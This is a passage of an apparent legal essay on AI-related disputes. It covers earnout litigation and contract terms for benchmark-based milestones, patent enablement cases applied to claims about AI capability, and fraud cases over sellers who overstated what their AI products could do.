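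In an earlier case, a business partner had promised not to compete in "Cellular Service", and regulators later created a new class of licence for mobile phones. The court likewise refused to extend the promise to the new licences.

The other iPlatform milestones still applied. Once the FDA had approved the robot through De Novo review, J&J could have used that version as the reference device for further 510(k) applications. J&J therefore had to seek De Novo approval to pursue the later payments, even though that approval would no longer trigger the first payment. J&J objected that De Novo applications succeed about half the time at best, compared with 84 to 86 percent for 510(k)s. The court preferred the evidence about this robot to the general statistics.

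### A payment described as nearly certain

One of Monarch's milestones, worth $100 million, depended on a J&J instrument for destroying diseased lung tissue. On a call in January 2019, J&J's chief executive, Alex Gorsky, told Moll that success was so certain that J&J regarded the money as an "effective up front" payment. But a patient in a study of the instrument had died the month before, and the FDA had opened an inspection. J&J's deal team had learned of this ten days before the call, but Auris didn't learn of it until after the sale.

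Will found that this was fraud, and the Supreme Court agreed. J&J argued that its own analysis still gave the milestone an 85 percent chance. LeGrow replied that a speaker who is recklessly indifferent to the truth can commit fraud without knowing the statement is false. A buyer in an AI deal would risk the same finding if it called a payment tied to a benchmark a formality while knowing that the publisher was about to withdraw the benchmark.

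### Putting a price on a lost chance

If the buyer has broken its promise, the court still has to work out what the sellers lost. Will multiplied each missed payment by the chance of earning it. For several payments due at different times, the general formula is

damages = Σ pᵢ × Mᵢ ÷ (1 + r)^tᵢ

where Mᵢ is a payment, pᵢ is the chance that the sellers would have earned it if the buyer had made the promised effort, tᵢ is the number of years until it falls due, and r is an annual discount rate that reflects the lower value of later money. Suppose a start-up's sellers had a 60 percent chance of $100 million after one year and a 40 percent chance of another $50 million after two. At a discount rate of 10 percent, their loss is

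(0.6 × $100 million ÷ 1.1) + (0.4 × $50 million ÷ 1.21) ≈ $71 million.

For the iPlatform milestones, Will averaged the probabilities that J&J and Auris's bankers had each estimated around the time of the deal. She didn't discount these payments, and she added interest for the years in which J&J had kept the money. She did discount the payment for the milestone in the fraud claim. Both sides' models had given that milestone an 85 percent chance, and she averaged their valuations of $58.0 million and $63.7 million, which differed partly because the models used different discount rates.

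| Milestones | Promised payment | Chance of success | Damages in 2024 | After the appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First iPlatform milestone | $400 million | 75% | $300 million | Nothing |
| Five later milestones | $750 million | 80% | $600 million | $600 million |
| Monarch lung milestone (fraud) | $100 million | 85% | $60.9 million | $60.9 million |

With interest, the 2024 award came to more than $1 billion. After the partial reversal of January 2026, the parties agreed on a final judgment of about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented Fortis.

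The weighting is arguably unfair to sellers. Will found that the five later milestones would probably have succeeded if J&J had kept its promise, which under the ordinary preponderance standard would have given the sellers the full $750 million. She answered that damages should match what the parties expected when they signed, and neither side had regarded the payments as certain. The sellers also had to prove that J&J's conduct caused the failure. Fortis couldn't prove this with reasonable certainty for the two sales milestones, worth $1 billion together, so the sellers got nothing for them.

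*SRS v. Alexion*, decided in the same court, applied the same approach to a drug. The pharmaceutical company Alexion bought Syntimmune in 2018 for $400 million plus up to $800 million in milestone payments, then abandoned Syntimmune's main drug after AstraZeneca took over Alexion in 2021. The contract measured Alexion's efforts against those that similar companies typically make. In September 2024 the judge found that early trial results had met the first milestone, worth $130 million, and that Alexion had broken its promise to make the required efforts toward the others. In her 2025 decision on damages, she weighted each lost payment by the probability that its milestone would have been met, and treated Alexion's own early estimates as the best evidence.

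There is good reason to trust a buyer's early estimates, because the buyer made them to decide how much to pay, before a lawsuit gave it a reason to skew them. J&J's expert argued that the model J&J had shown its own board was outdated, but J&J had described the later changes as "slight" in internal messages, and the probabilities for the relevant milestones had stayed the same.

AI estimates may go out of date much sooner, as Todd's forecast for FrontierMath did. If a buyer had been equally pessimistic and the court relied on its estimate, the seller would recover far too little. Delaware judges can also consider later events when they reconstruct what the parties could reasonably have expected. In AI cases, useful evidence might include the scores that similar developers achieved by the deadline. Those developers would need to have comparable money and computing power, because a frontier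 laboratory's success is weak evidence of what a 40-person start-up would have done.

### Giving the sellers their time back

A court that acts early enough can restore the sellers' chance to earn an earnout instead of awarding damages for its loss. The South Korean games publisher Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the game Subnautica, for $500 million and an earnout of up to $250 million. Under the formula described in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Will, 2026), Krafton owed nothing on the studio's first $69.8 million of revenue and $3.12 for every dollar above that, so revenue of about $150 million would have earned the maximum.

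The contract let the studio's founders and its chief executive, Ted Gill, keep operational control, and allowed Krafton to dismiss them only for serious misconduct. When internal forecasts showed that Subnautica 2 would easily trigger the earnout, Krafton's chief executive asked an AI chatbot how to take over the studio. Krafton then locked the studio out of its publishing platform and dismissed all three leaders, saying that the game was not ready. After the sellers sued, Krafton dropped this explanation and offered new ones, but Will found them to be pretexts.

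In March 2026 Will reinstated Gill and let him decide when to release the game. She also extended the earnout period by 258 days, the time he had been out of his job (Troutman Pepper Locke, *Time Back on the Clock*, 2026). The deadline moved from 31 December 2025 to 15 September 2026, and the sellers kept an option to extend it to 15 March 2027. Will postponed the question of whether Krafton also owed damages for harming the earnout to a second phase of the case.

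The sellers had an unusually strong contract. Sellers without a right to run the business may have to prove the buyer's motive. Reed Smith's *Delaware courts sharpen focus on post-closing earn-out disputes* describes a case in which the court said that decisions that merely reduce revenue do not breach the implied covenant. The sellers must show that the buyer intended to avoid the earnout.

Extending the deadline works less well for AI than for a video game. If a buyer takes away a team's computing power for 258 days, a later deadline gives back the lost time, but it also lets the team use new methods and better models that other developers will have published by then. A target that was hard under the original deadline may have become easy, and the buyer could fairly complain that the court had given the sellers a better deal than the one they lost. A judge could respond by shortening the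 extension or by awarding damages based on the original deadline.

### When the benchmark is withdrawn

Suppose a cloud company buys the coding start-up and promises another $100 million if the start-up's model scores 80 percent on a named public benchmark by 31 December. In September the model scores 74 percent. In October the publisher withdraws the benchmark because many of its answers are wrong. The contract doesn't mention withdrawal.

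No reported decision appears to cover this situation, and the closest authority is the ruling on J&J's first milestone. The result would depend on exactly what happened and when.

| What happened | Likely result in Delaware |
|---|---|
| The model scored 80% before the withdrawal | The buyer pays, because the contract asked for a score and the model achieved it |
| The publisher disowned the benchmark but left the tasks and scoring software online, and the model scored 80% in December | The buyer probably pays, unless the contract required an official score |
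| The publisher shut down the only system that could score the model | The buyer does not pay |
| The publisher replaced the benchmark with a corrected version, and the model scored 80% on that | The buyer probably does not pay, because the contract named the old version |
| The buyer had withheld promised computing power, and the model would otherwise have reached 80% before October | The buyer pays damages weighted by the chance of success |

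A strict reading can therefore help either side. The sellers lose if nobody can run the test any more, however good their model is. But if someone can still run it, the buyer may have to pay for a high score on a test that no engineer trusts. The buyer will say that it wanted a capable model rather than a high score, but under LeGrow's reasoning it should have put that in the contract.

The sellers have a somewhat better argument than Auris had. The court held that the parties to J&J's contract had already assigned the risk, because the contract referred to "developments" at the FDA and warned that the payments might never fall due. A contract that only names a benchmark assigns the risk less clearly. However, the sellers would also have to show that nobody could have anticipated the withdrawal, and people who build AI models know that benchmarks become less useful over time. A Delaware court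 would probably reject the claim. Courts elsewhere may be more generous. German law, for example, allows a judge to adapt a contract when the circumstances on which it was based have changed fundamentally.

The sellers would do better to look for a breach by the buyer. If the buyer had published the benchmark and withdrew it to escape payment, the buyer would break any promise like J&J's not to act with the intention of avoiding the earnout. If the contract let the buyer choose a replacement test, the implied covenant would require the buyer to choose in good faith.

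Many contracts also require the parties to renegotiate any term that becomes impossible to enforce. J&J's contract had such a clause, but Fortis raised it on appeal only in a footnote, and the court refused to consider it. LeGrow added that it was far from clear how a court could enforce the clause so late.

### Terms that would avoid the dispute

After the J&J case, Holmes, Halper and colleagues suggested in *Delaware Supreme Court's Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract* that a milestone be defined to include alternative or successor routes. *Earnout Lessons from Del. Supreme Court Decision in J&J v. Fortis Advisors* (2026), a DealLawyers blog post, relays the law firm Fried Frank's advice to plan for the regulator eliminating, replacing or modifying the approval named in the contract, even if this seems unlikely.

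For a benchmark, naming a successor is not enough, because 80 percent on one test may correspond to 50 percent on another. The contract also needs a way to convert the pass mark. One method uses other models as a yardstick. Suppose that one public model scored 76 percent on the old benchmark and 41 percent on the new one, and another scored 84 and 53. The old pass mark of 80 lies halfway between the two models, so the new one should be

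(41 + 53) ÷ 2 = 47 percent.

Two models are too few for a $100 million decision, and a real contract should use perhaps ten. The method also carries over the old benchmark's faults. If one of the public models scored 84 percent by memorising leaked answers, it will do worse on the new test than a model that reached 84 percent without them, and the new pass mark will be too low.

A hidden test set avoids much of this. When the parties sign, they can pay an outside organisation to write several hundred tasks like the benchmark's and keep them secret until the deadline. The organisation runs a few existing models on both sets so that the parties can agree on a pass mark before either knows who will benefit. Secrecy makes leaks less likely, and no publisher can withdraw the test. The test might cost a few hundred thousand dollars, which is little next to the payment but too much for a small deal.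 The tasks may still contain errors, so the contract should let either side challenge individual tasks after the result, under a procedure that removes a bad task for everybody.

The contract should name the scorer, define its authority as it would any other expert's, and name a replacement in case the scorer closes down or starts working for one of the parties.

Computing power deserves its own clause, because a buyer can withhold it from a model without deciding to cancel the project. If the contract required only "commercially reasonable efforts", a judge would have to reconstruct years of internal budgets. The buyer could instead promise a fixed number of chip-hours each month, or the same priority in the queue that its own leading model receives. The priority promise resembles the "priority" clause in the J&J contract, and works only if the sellers can see the records. A fixed quantity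 is easier to check but may look small after two years. The contract can combine the two promises and extend the deadline by a day for every day on which the buyer falls short, which would give the sellers a remedy like the one in the Krafton case without a trial.

Buyers often merge what they have bought into their own products. Under J&J's contract, "derivatives of iPlatform" counted towards the milestones, so a combined robot could have triggered the payments. An AI contract should likewise specify whether a model counts if the buyer trains it on the start-up's data or builds it from parts of both companies' systems. Otherwise the buyer could reach 80 percent with a merged model and argue that the start-up's own model never did.

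Finally, the parties can agree in advance on a payment in case no test can show whether the milestone was met. If the founders put the chance of success at 80 percent and the buyer at 30, they might agree on $55 million of a $100 million earnout, halfway between their two valuations. That sum would be wrong in hindsight, since the founders would have been owed either the full amount or nothing. But both sides would have accepted it before either knew the outcome, and a judge would not have to estimate the probability of success years later.

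## Deciding whether a few results support a broad claim: patent enablement

An earnout usually specifies one result, such as 80 percent on one benchmark, but advertising for AI products tends to be much broader. A developer may test its model on 50 programming tasks and then announce that the model can do the work of a software engineer. American patent judges have been deciding since the nineteenth century whether a few results can support a broad claim, which is close to the question of whether 50 tasks can support the developer's statement.

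### The bargain behind a patent

To get a patent, an inventor must tell the public how to make and use the invention. In return, the government lets the inventor stop others from using it for a limited time, usually ending 20 years after the application. The numbered sentences called claims define what others may not do, and the rest of the patent contains the instructions. If the claims cover more than the inventor taught, the public is kept from using things it was never shown how to make or use.

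Section 112(a) of the US patent statute, quoted in RPX's *Supreme Court Reaffirms Enablement Standard* (2023), requires a patent to describe the invention in "such full, clear, concise, and exact terms" that a person of ordinary skill in the field can make and use it. This hypothetical person has the field's usual training and can carry out routine experiments, so a patent may leave out what the field already knows. The description must be sufficient on the filing date, so an inventor cannot fill a gap in it with a method that somebody else published two years later.

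A patent examiner must first give a reason to doubt that the application teaches what it claims, and the applicant must then answer with evidence. After the office grants a patent, a challenger in court must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the patent doesn't teach what it claims. Enablement is a legal conclusion that rests on findings of fact, so judges can overturn a jury's verdict on it more easily than an ordinary factual finding.

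### One fibre that worked

In the 1880s two inventors, Sawyer and Man, held a patent on an electric lamp. Its broadest claims covered any light-giving carbon conductor "made from a fibrous or textile material". The inventors had used carbonised paper. The patent's owner sued a company that sold Thomas Edison's lamps, whose burner was a six-inch strip of carbonised bamboo. Bamboo is fibrous, so Edison's lamp fell within the wording of these claims.

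In *The Incandescent Lamp Patent* (1895), the U.S. Supreme Court held the broad claims invalid and left only a narrow claim to carbonised paper, which the patent's owner admitted Edison had not infringed. Edison and his assistants had spent months testing plants and found only about three species of bamboo, one cane from the Amazon and one or two agave fibres suitable. Most fibrous materials did not work, and knowing that paper worked did not help in finding the others that would.

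The justices added that Sawyer and Man might have deserved their broad claim if they had discovered a quality common to all fibrous materials that made them suitable for lamps. This matters for AI because one or two examples can support a claim about a large class if there is good reason to expect the rest of the class to behave the same way.

### Four out of nine, or four out of 143

The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears nearly all American patent appeals, set out the modern standard for enablement in a case about a blood test for hepatitis B. The test used antibodies, proteins that each bind to a particular target. Jack Wands and his co-inventors claimed the use of every antibody of one type (IgM) that bound to the virus's surface protein with at least a stated strength. To make such an antibody, a laboratory immunises mice, fuses their immune cells with tumour cells, and screens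 the resulting hybrid cells for those that produce the right antibody.

The patent office thought this process too unreliable. According to the Federal Circuit's *In re Wands* (1988), the inventors had carried out ten fusions before they applied. The first four produced nothing, and the next six produced 143 cell lines whose antibodies bound strongly to the target. The inventors analysed only nine of these cell lines further and froze the others. Four of the nine met every term of the claim.

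The patent office divided the four successful cell lines by all 143 and got a success rate of 2.8 percent, while the inventors divided by the nine they had tested and got 44 percent. The court sided with the inventors because the other 134 lines were untested and so hadn't been shown to fail. Under the office's method, saving more cells without testing them would have lowered an applicant's success rate. The judges also said that an "experiment" in this field is the whole procedure, from mouse to finished antibody. The inventors had completed that procedure three times and succeeded each time, so the same records also gave a success rate of 100 percent if counted this way.

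The inventors argued, correctly, that the patent office's figure implied extraordinary luck. If only four of the 143 lines had been suitable, nine lines picked at random would have included all four about once in 130,000 tries. But Judge Pauline Newman, who dissented in part, noted the office's point that nobody had shown that the nine were a random sample. She thought four examples were too few to support a claim to the entire class.

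Courts still use the eight factors that the majority listed for deciding whether a patent leaves its readers too much experimentation.

| Factor | The record in Wands |
|---|---|
| Amount of experimentation needed | Three full procedures, each of which produced a suitable antibody |
| Guidance in the patent | Detailed instructions, down to the strain of mouse |
| Working examples | Four antibodies |
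| Nature of the invention | Researchers in this field expect to screen many cells |
| State of earlier knowledge | All the methods were well known |
| Skill of people in the field | High |
| Predictability | 2.8, 44 or 100 percent, depending on the method of counting |
| Breadth of the claims | Every IgM antibody above a stated strength against one protein |

The judges weighed these factors together and set no numerical cut-off. They wrote that even a 2.8 percent success rate would not have decided the case. The majority hardly discussed breadth, which was Judge Newman's main concern.

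### Twenty-six antibodies

Thirty-five years later, breadth decided a dispute between Amgen and Sanofi, which both sell antibodies that lower cholesterol by blocking a protein called PCSK9. Each had patented its own antibody in 2011. In 2014, Amgen obtained two further patents that covered every antibody that binds to a particular region of PCSK9 and blocks it. The patents gave the exact structure of 26 such antibodies. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2023) reports that the claims covered potentially millions more.

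Amgen's patents offered two ways to find the others. A reader could generate many antibodies in a laboratory and test which ones worked, or take one of the 26, swap some of its building blocks for similar ones and test the result. A jury sided with Amgen, but the trial judge overruled it. The Federal Circuit agreed with the judge, holding that no reasonable factfinder could conclude that the patents gave adequate guidance "beyond the narrow scope" of the 26 examples (Ropes & Gray, 2023).

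The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously affirmed this in *Amgen Inc. et al. v. Sanofi et al* (2023). Justice Neil Gorsuch's rule, as quoted by Crouch, was "The more one claims, the more one must enable." A patent may leave readers to do a reasonable amount of experimentation, as Gibson Dunn (2023) notes, but it must enable the full scope of the claim. Amgen's two methods required other scientists to repeat Amgen's own search. Gorsuch relied on the lamp case and repeated its qualification about a shared quality, but Amgen had not identified a shared quality that would let readers pick out the working antibodies without testing them.

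The Federal Circuit has since applied the rule to several kinds of claim. In *Medytox v. Galderma* (2023), the patent claimed a botulinum toxin treatment to which at least 50 percent of patients responded, and reported response rates of 52, 61 and 62 percent. The court read the claim as covering rates up to 100 percent and upheld the patent office's refusal because nobody had shown how to get above 62 percent. In *Baxalta v. Genentech* (2023), a patent on haemophilia treatments disclosed 11 antibodies and claimed all antibodies with a certain effect. The court saw no material difference from *Amgen* and held the patent invalid, but said that the *Wands* factors remained good law.

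*Baxalta* and *Wands* are hard to reconcile completely, because the inventors in both cases found their antibodies by fusing and screening cells. In *Wands* the court was satisfied that a reader could reliably get *an* antibody of the right kind. Since *Amgen*, it has asked whether a reader could get the whole class.

Two decisions from 2025 limit the rule. In a dispute over Novartis's heart drug Entresto, the court held that a patent did not have to enable a form of the drug that nobody knew of at the filing date. In *Agilent v. Synthego*, it refused to apply *Amgen* to an earlier publication a challenger cited to show that an invention was not new. Such a publication does not let anyone exclude competitors, so there is less reason to require it to enable a whole class.

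### A machine that gave out more energy than it took in

An enablement dispute can also be about whether the claimed invention is possible at all. In 1980 Joseph Newman, an inventor from Mississippi, applied for a patent on an "Energy Generation System Having Higher Energy Output Than Input". It was a battery-powered motor in which a heavy magnet turned beside or inside an enormous coil of copper wire. The patent office's appeal board accepted that a skilled worker could build the motor, but not that it could exceed 100 percent efficiency. If it did, it could feed some of its output back into itself and run forever. The board held that when an application contradicts known science, the examiner only has to point this out. The applicant must then prove that the invention is consistent with the science or that the science is wrong.

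Newman sued in 1983, and the judge referred the case to a special master, an outsider appointed to examine part of a lawsuit. The Federal Circuit's *Newman v. Quigg* (1989) describes the evidence given to the master. Newman offered several reports of tests, at universities and elsewhere, that appeared to show the machine producing more electrical energy than its batteries supplied. The opposing evidence was an affidavit from an expert at the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), the government's measurement laboratory, who called the result "impossible". In 1984 the master reported that nothing corroborated Newman's theory, but that the evidence for the machine's performance was "overwhelming" and no factual evidence contradicted it. He concluded that Newman was entitled to a patent if he met the other legal requirements.

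The master was wrong about the machine, but his report is easy to understand, because Newman had produced measurements, however poor, while the Patent Office had produced an opinion. The trial judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson, declined to adopt the report because it apparently contradicted the first law of thermodynamics, according to IPWatchdog's *The Patent Law of Perpetual Motion* (2011). Jackson sent the application back to a new examiner, who also rejected it. In October 1985 he ordered Newman to hand over a machine for NBS to test. Newman challenged the order. The appeal court allowed the tests but made Jackson drop or change his orders letting the government dismantle and destroy the machine, according to the law review note *In re Newman*.

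#### The tests

*Newman v. Quigg* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1988), Jackson's final ruling, describes how the tests were arranged. In February 1986 Newman came to the laboratory, connected a pack of 116 nine-volt batteries, grounded the machine to a wall outlet and started it by hand. Robert Hebner, who led the team, asked Newman where to measure the output, and Newman's lawyer advised him not to answer. In March the team published a plan that showed the ground connection and said it would measure output through resistors attached to the coil. Newman did not object. He had insisted on the right to have observers at every test, but he sent none in three months.

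Hebner, Stenbakken and Hillhouse (1986), in *Report of Tests on Joseph Newman's Device*, describe the measurements. Because the machine was one of a kind, the team measured both input and output in at least two nearly independent ways. Efficiency was

output power ÷ input power × 100 percent,

so Newman needed a figure above 100. The court counted 77 measurements, with efficiencies from 27 to 77 percent. The top figure came from a method that the team knew to overstate output by about ten points. After correction, the highest efficiency was 67 percent, give or take 6. The machine lost between 2.2 and 4.9 watts in every test.

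Sparks burned the adhesive tape on one of the machine's moving parts, and efficiency fell as the tape wore out. The team therefore kept fitting fresh tape, which gave the best results. AI testers would call this an honest effort at elicitation, and it makes the negative result much more convincing.

At trial, Newman's lawyer attacked the set-up in cross-examination. Newman's main witness, the physicist Roger Hastings, suggested that bursts of radio-frequency current were recharging the batteries and that the team had filtered them out. Leary, an Associated Press reporter, recorded further complaints that the instruments were unconventional and that others could not repeat the tests.

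| Objection | Answer |
|---|---|
| The team grounded the machine, although Newman's diagrams showed no ground | Newman had grounded it himself, and the published plan showed the connection |
| Filters removed the bursts of current | High-frequency power came to less than 3 percent of the rest, and the filter made the machine look slightly more efficient than it was |
| The team never measured battery life | Newman's application did not expressly claim that the machine recharged batteries, and the team's meters showed net power flowing out of them |
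| Other laboratories could not repeat the tests | The team agreed that few laboratories had the equipment, but several of its instruments gave consistent results |

Jackson accepted the tests in full. He inferred from Newman's conduct that Newman had expected to fail, and called his later objections rationalisations. He also rejected the suggestion that NBS was biased, noting that it had been reluctant to take the job. An inventor might still have been uneasy about the testers, because the director of NBS wrote in his foreword to the report that he could think of no way to build a machine that did what Newman claimed.

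Jackson ruled against Newman because the invention did not do what Newman said it did, and because the application did not disclose how anyone could make it do so. He accepted that the evidence might, at best, show a machine that ran on dry batteries for longer than some others. But Newman had based his whole claim on getting more energy out of the machine than he put in.

The Federal Circuit affirmed the decision in 1989, in an opinion by the same Judge Newman, who was not related to the inventor. She wrote that a court could accept thermodynamics and still keep an open mind about unexplained results, but that once the inventor's device had failed the test, the explanation for his results no longer mattered. According to IPWatchdog, her opinion rested mainly on timing, because the inventor saw the test plan in advance and complained only afterwards. A developer in an AI case should expect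 the same treatment if it receives a test protocol and objects to the prompt and the token limit only after seeing the score.

### Claims that most of a field rejects

Cold fusion, the supposed production of nuclear energy at around room temperature, is a less extreme case because no basic law of physics rules it out as plainly. Mitchell Swartz applied for a patent on a related process. According to Quimbee's case summary, *In re Swartz*, the examiner cited publications that had found cold fusion results impossible to reproduce, and Swartz did not submit enough evidence that his process worked. The Federal Circuit's *In Re Mitchell R. Swartz* (2000) affirmed the rejection for lack of utility and for lack of enablement, since nobody can learn to use a process that does not work. Swartz lost a second appeal on another application in 2002.

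Scientific consensus therefore shifts the burden to the applicant without making the claim unprovable. IPWatchdog gives the example of baldness treatments, which the patent office routinely rejected as impossible until applicants produced proof that some hair grew back.

Courts should apply this approach cautiously to AI. Conservation of energy has survived every test for well over a century. Researchers' opinions about what AI cannot do have a far worse record, as the 2024 forecast that put AI's first important mathematical discovery around 2054 shows. An expert who has not run the model in dispute but testifies that language models cannot do some task is in the same position as the NBS expert whose affidavit failed to persuade the special master, except that the AI expert cannot cite the laws of thermodynamics in support.

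### "The model can do the work of a software engineer"

In all these cases, judges compared how broad the claim was with how much the inventor had shown, and asked how much trial and error others would still need. The same method works for judging the claims in an advertisement.

Suppose a developer tells customers that its model can do the work of a software engineer. A customer sues, and the developer's expert lists 50 tasks that the model solved. Each task was to fix a bug in a public Python project, and came with a clear description of the fault and automatic tests to check the repair. The model had attempted 62 such tasks in all, and the developer's staff wrote the prompts.

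The 50 bug-fixing tasks cover only one part of a software engineer's job. Engineers also find out what users want, design systems, review colleagues' work, maintain old programs, and decide what not to build. Much of this work takes place in private code over months, with no automatic test to show whether it was done correctly.

| Wands factor, adapted | Evidence in the example | Support for the claim |
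|---|---|---|
| How much work must a customer do to get a similar result? | About an hour of preparation and checking per bug; unknown for other work | Partial |
| How much guidance does the developer give? | It published its prompts, tools and settings | Strong |
| How many examples are there, and out of how many attempts? | 50 of 62, all of one type | Strong for bugs, none for the rest |
| Can the user recognise a success? | Yes where automatic tests exist, often not in design work | Partial |
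| What can comparable models already do? | They fix bugs routinely | Partial |
| How skilled must the user be? | The developer's staff got these results; customers have ordinary programmers | Weak |
| Does success on one task predict success on another? | Nobody tested private code or long projects | Weak |
| How broad is the claim? | A whole occupation | Weak |

A judge would not add up these scores, but the conclusion is clear enough. The evidence supports a claim that the model can usually fix well-described bugs in public Python projects that have automatic tests, but not a claim about the occupation. If the customer bought the model to fix exactly such bugs, however, it may not have been harmed by the claim being too broad.

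By the reasoning in *Wands*, if the developer had 500 tasks available and ran only 62, the customer cannot count the 438 untested tasks as failures. But if the developer ran all 500 and listed only the 50 successes, the success rate is 10 percent. The expert should have to disclose which of these happened and how the developer chose the 62, since it may have picked tasks it expected the model to solve.

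The developer could repair its claim by showing results from across the job, including design, maintenance and long projects. Or it could try to show that models which succeed at these 50 tasks also succeed at the rest of an engineer's work, a link that would play the same role as the shared quality in the lamp case. Employers rely on a similar link when they hire a programmer after a few interview problems, because people who can solve such problems have usually learned much else too. The developer would have to prove that the link holds for models.

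### How far the analogy goes

A developer's lawyer could rightly point out that patents and AI models differ. Enablement requires that strangers be able to repeat a result from a public text, but the companies that build frontier models keep their weights and training methods secret, so no customer could build the model from its documentation.

But a customer who rents a model only needs to be able to use it, whereas a patent must also teach how to make the invention. When words cannot fully describe an invention involving living cells, patent law lets the inventors deposit a sample where others can obtain it, as the inventors in *Wands* did with one of their cell lines. Keeping a fixed copy of a model with an outside custodian would serve a similar purpose. The examiner in *Wands* pointed out that such a deposit gives the public only that one cell line, not the whole claimed class. Similarly,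 access to the model would let the customer confirm the 50 repairs but would not show that the model can do anything else.

Another difference is that a model may solve a task one day and fail it the next. This makes its results harder to judge, but courts have dealt with similar variation before. The efficiency of Newman's machine varied, and biologists expect most of the cells they screen to be useless. In both cases the record contained repeated results, so the judges could see how much they varied.

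AI models fail unevenly, which is a harder problem. A model may repair a difficult bug and then fail on one that any engineer would consider easier. Tasks that look alike to a person may not be alike for the model, so a court cannot assume that success on one task extends to others that seem similar. Breadth is also hard to measure, because there is no agreed list of everything a software engineer does. But unevenness makes it more important to compare the scope of the claim with the scope of the results, because predictability is one of the *Wands* factors. Edison could not tell from one plant whether the next would work, so a claim to all fibrous materials needed more support than success with paper.

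The strictness of *Amgen* should not carry over to disputes over AI capability. A patent claim fails entirely if the patent does not enable its full scope, because the owner can keep competitors out of the whole class it claims. An advertisement does not exclude anyone, and readers interpret ordinary statements about ability with some common sense. No human software engineer can do every task in the profession, yet people do not consider the job title false. A seller who promises "at least 80 percent" is setting a minimum and, unlike the patent owner in *Medytox*, does not have to show how to reach 100 percent. A court in an AI case can ask whether the evidence covers the uses a reasonable customer would have had in mind, and can award damages only for the uses it does not cover.

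Comparing scope is also useful against claims that a model *cannot* do something. Suppose the developer in the power-network case tells the regulator that no amateur could carry out an attack with its model's help, and offers 50 failed attempts as proof. Its claim covers every amateur, every prompt and every number of tries, so it is far broader than the claim about software engineers. If everyone used the same few prompts, the 50 failures would show little more than that those prompts did not work. The developer would have a stronger case if it could identify a shared reason for the failures, such as a missing technical skill that every version of the attack requires.

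## Proving that a seller overstated what its AI could do

The developer with 50 repaired bugs had a model that could repair them, but sellers whose AI claims have come before an American court or regulator have often had much less. One had no working product, and another allegedly paid people in the Philippines to do what its AI was supposed to do. The table shows where the main cases stood in early December 2026.

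| Seller | Claim | Who had tested the product | Did the seller contest the facts? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movado, a physiotherapy app | It is a "fully autonomous exercise coach" | Nobody, as far as the ruling shows | Barely; one founder admitted the main ones | Investor won a fraud claim without a trial |
| Nate, a shopping app | AI completes 93 to 97 percent of purchases | The company tracked its own automation rate | Yes | Criminal and civil cases pending at last report |
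| Kubient, an advertising company | Its AI prevents far more fraud than rival products | Nobody, on real data | No | Chief executive went to prison |
| Workado, an AI text detector | It is 98.3 percent accurate | The students who built the underlying model | It neither admitted nor denied them | Settlement |
| Tesla, a car maker | "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" | The case was about the names | Yes | Tesla lost, then changed its marketing |

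An investor who alleges fraud under Delaware law must prove five things, which McCormick (2026) lists in the Movado ruling, *Kevin Kulak v. Itshak (“Itzik”) On, et al*. The seller must have made a false statement, known that it was false or been recklessly indifferent to the truth, and meant it to influence the investor. The investor must have justifiably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Only the first requirement concerns the technology, and lawyers prove the others with emails, slides and testimony.

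### Sales talk, opinion, forecast and fact

A statement must be capable of being false before anyone can sue over it. Lawyers call sales talk "puffery" when it is so vague that no reasonable buyer would rely on it. Suppose the founder of the contract-drafting start-up makes four statements to the investor.

| Statement | Kind | What the investor would need to show |
|---|---|---|
| "Our AI is a revolution in legal work" | Sales talk | Usually nothing would be enough |
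| "We believe it drafts as well as a junior lawyer" | Opinion | The founder did not believe it, or hid facts that undermined it |
| "It will work without paralegals by next summer" | Forecast | The founder knew that this was unrealistic |
| "It drafts our customers' contracts without human help" | Fact | Paralegals were doing the drafting at the time |

A seller can mislead investors even when it prefaces a claim with "we believe". In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court explained that an honestly held opinion can be misleading if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. For example, a founder who gives an opinion of an AI's drafting ability should mention that the company's engineers have just reported that half the drafts are unusable.

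A 1995 federal statute gives forecasts more protection. Shareholders usually can't sue a listed company over a forecast if it came with meaningful warnings, or if they can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. The statute does not protect private start-ups or statements made in a company's first sale of shares to the public. In September 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit by Tesla shareholders over Elon Musk's statements about self-driving, and treated his predictions of when the technology would arrive as forecasts.

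Even a statement of fact can have more than one meaning. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, called its cars driverless. In November 2023 its chief executive acknowledged that remote staff assisted the cars 2 to 4 percent of the time. "Driverless" was true in the sense that nobody sat behind the wheel, but it would have misled passengers who took it to mean that no human helped.

The start-up's founder might instead say only that the software *can* draft contracts without help. Proof that paralegals wrote last month's contracts would not refute this capability claim, because the company might have used them to save on computing costs or to reassure nervous customers. The fourth statement in the table is about what happened, so the company's own records can show that it is false. Most of the AI cases so far have involved statements of this kind.

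### An app that was only a "vision"

*Kulak v. On*, decided on 24 April 2026, concerned a phone app that was supposed to analyse muscle and joint problems and guide users through exercises. The siblings Itzik and Keren-Or On founded Movado to sell it. In June 2020 they sent Kevin Kulak an investor presentation that described the app in the present tense, as if it were already watching users exercise. Kulak lent the company $250,000 that autumn. The founders shut it down in March 2022, and Kulak sued in January 2023.

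When Kulak's lawyer questioned her under oath, Keren-Or, who had prepared the slides, admitted that Movado had no working product at the time and that the autonomous platform was a "vision". Her brother said that he was "not a technical person". He then invoked his Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination 18 times when the lawyer asked whether the technology had worked.

McCormick granted Kulak summary judgment on the fraud claim, meaning he won it without a trial because there was no real dispute about the important facts. She found that Keren-Or had known the slides were false and that Itzik had been reckless, because a reasonable person would at least find out whether the technology worked before asking investors for millions of dollars. The founders argued that the slides were forward-looking, but McCormick rejected this because the slides used the present tense and didn't warn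 that the app was unfinished.

McCormick mentions no test of the app in her opinion, and she did not need one after Keren-Or's admission. The founders' lawyer had withdrawn in March 2024, so they opposed the motion themselves, and they offered no evidence against Kulak's sworn statement that he had relied on the slides.

A good lawyer might have given the founders a stronger defence. When asked whether the app could analyse a user and produce a personal plan, Keren-Or also answered "very partially" and "work in progress". With a prototype and an engineer's sworn statement, the founders might have forced a trial over how much the app could do. They could also have argued that McCormick should not have assessed the technology as of June 2020, when they sent the slides, because Kulak signed his loan agreements in September and November. Nobody seems to have offered evidence that the app had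 improved by then.

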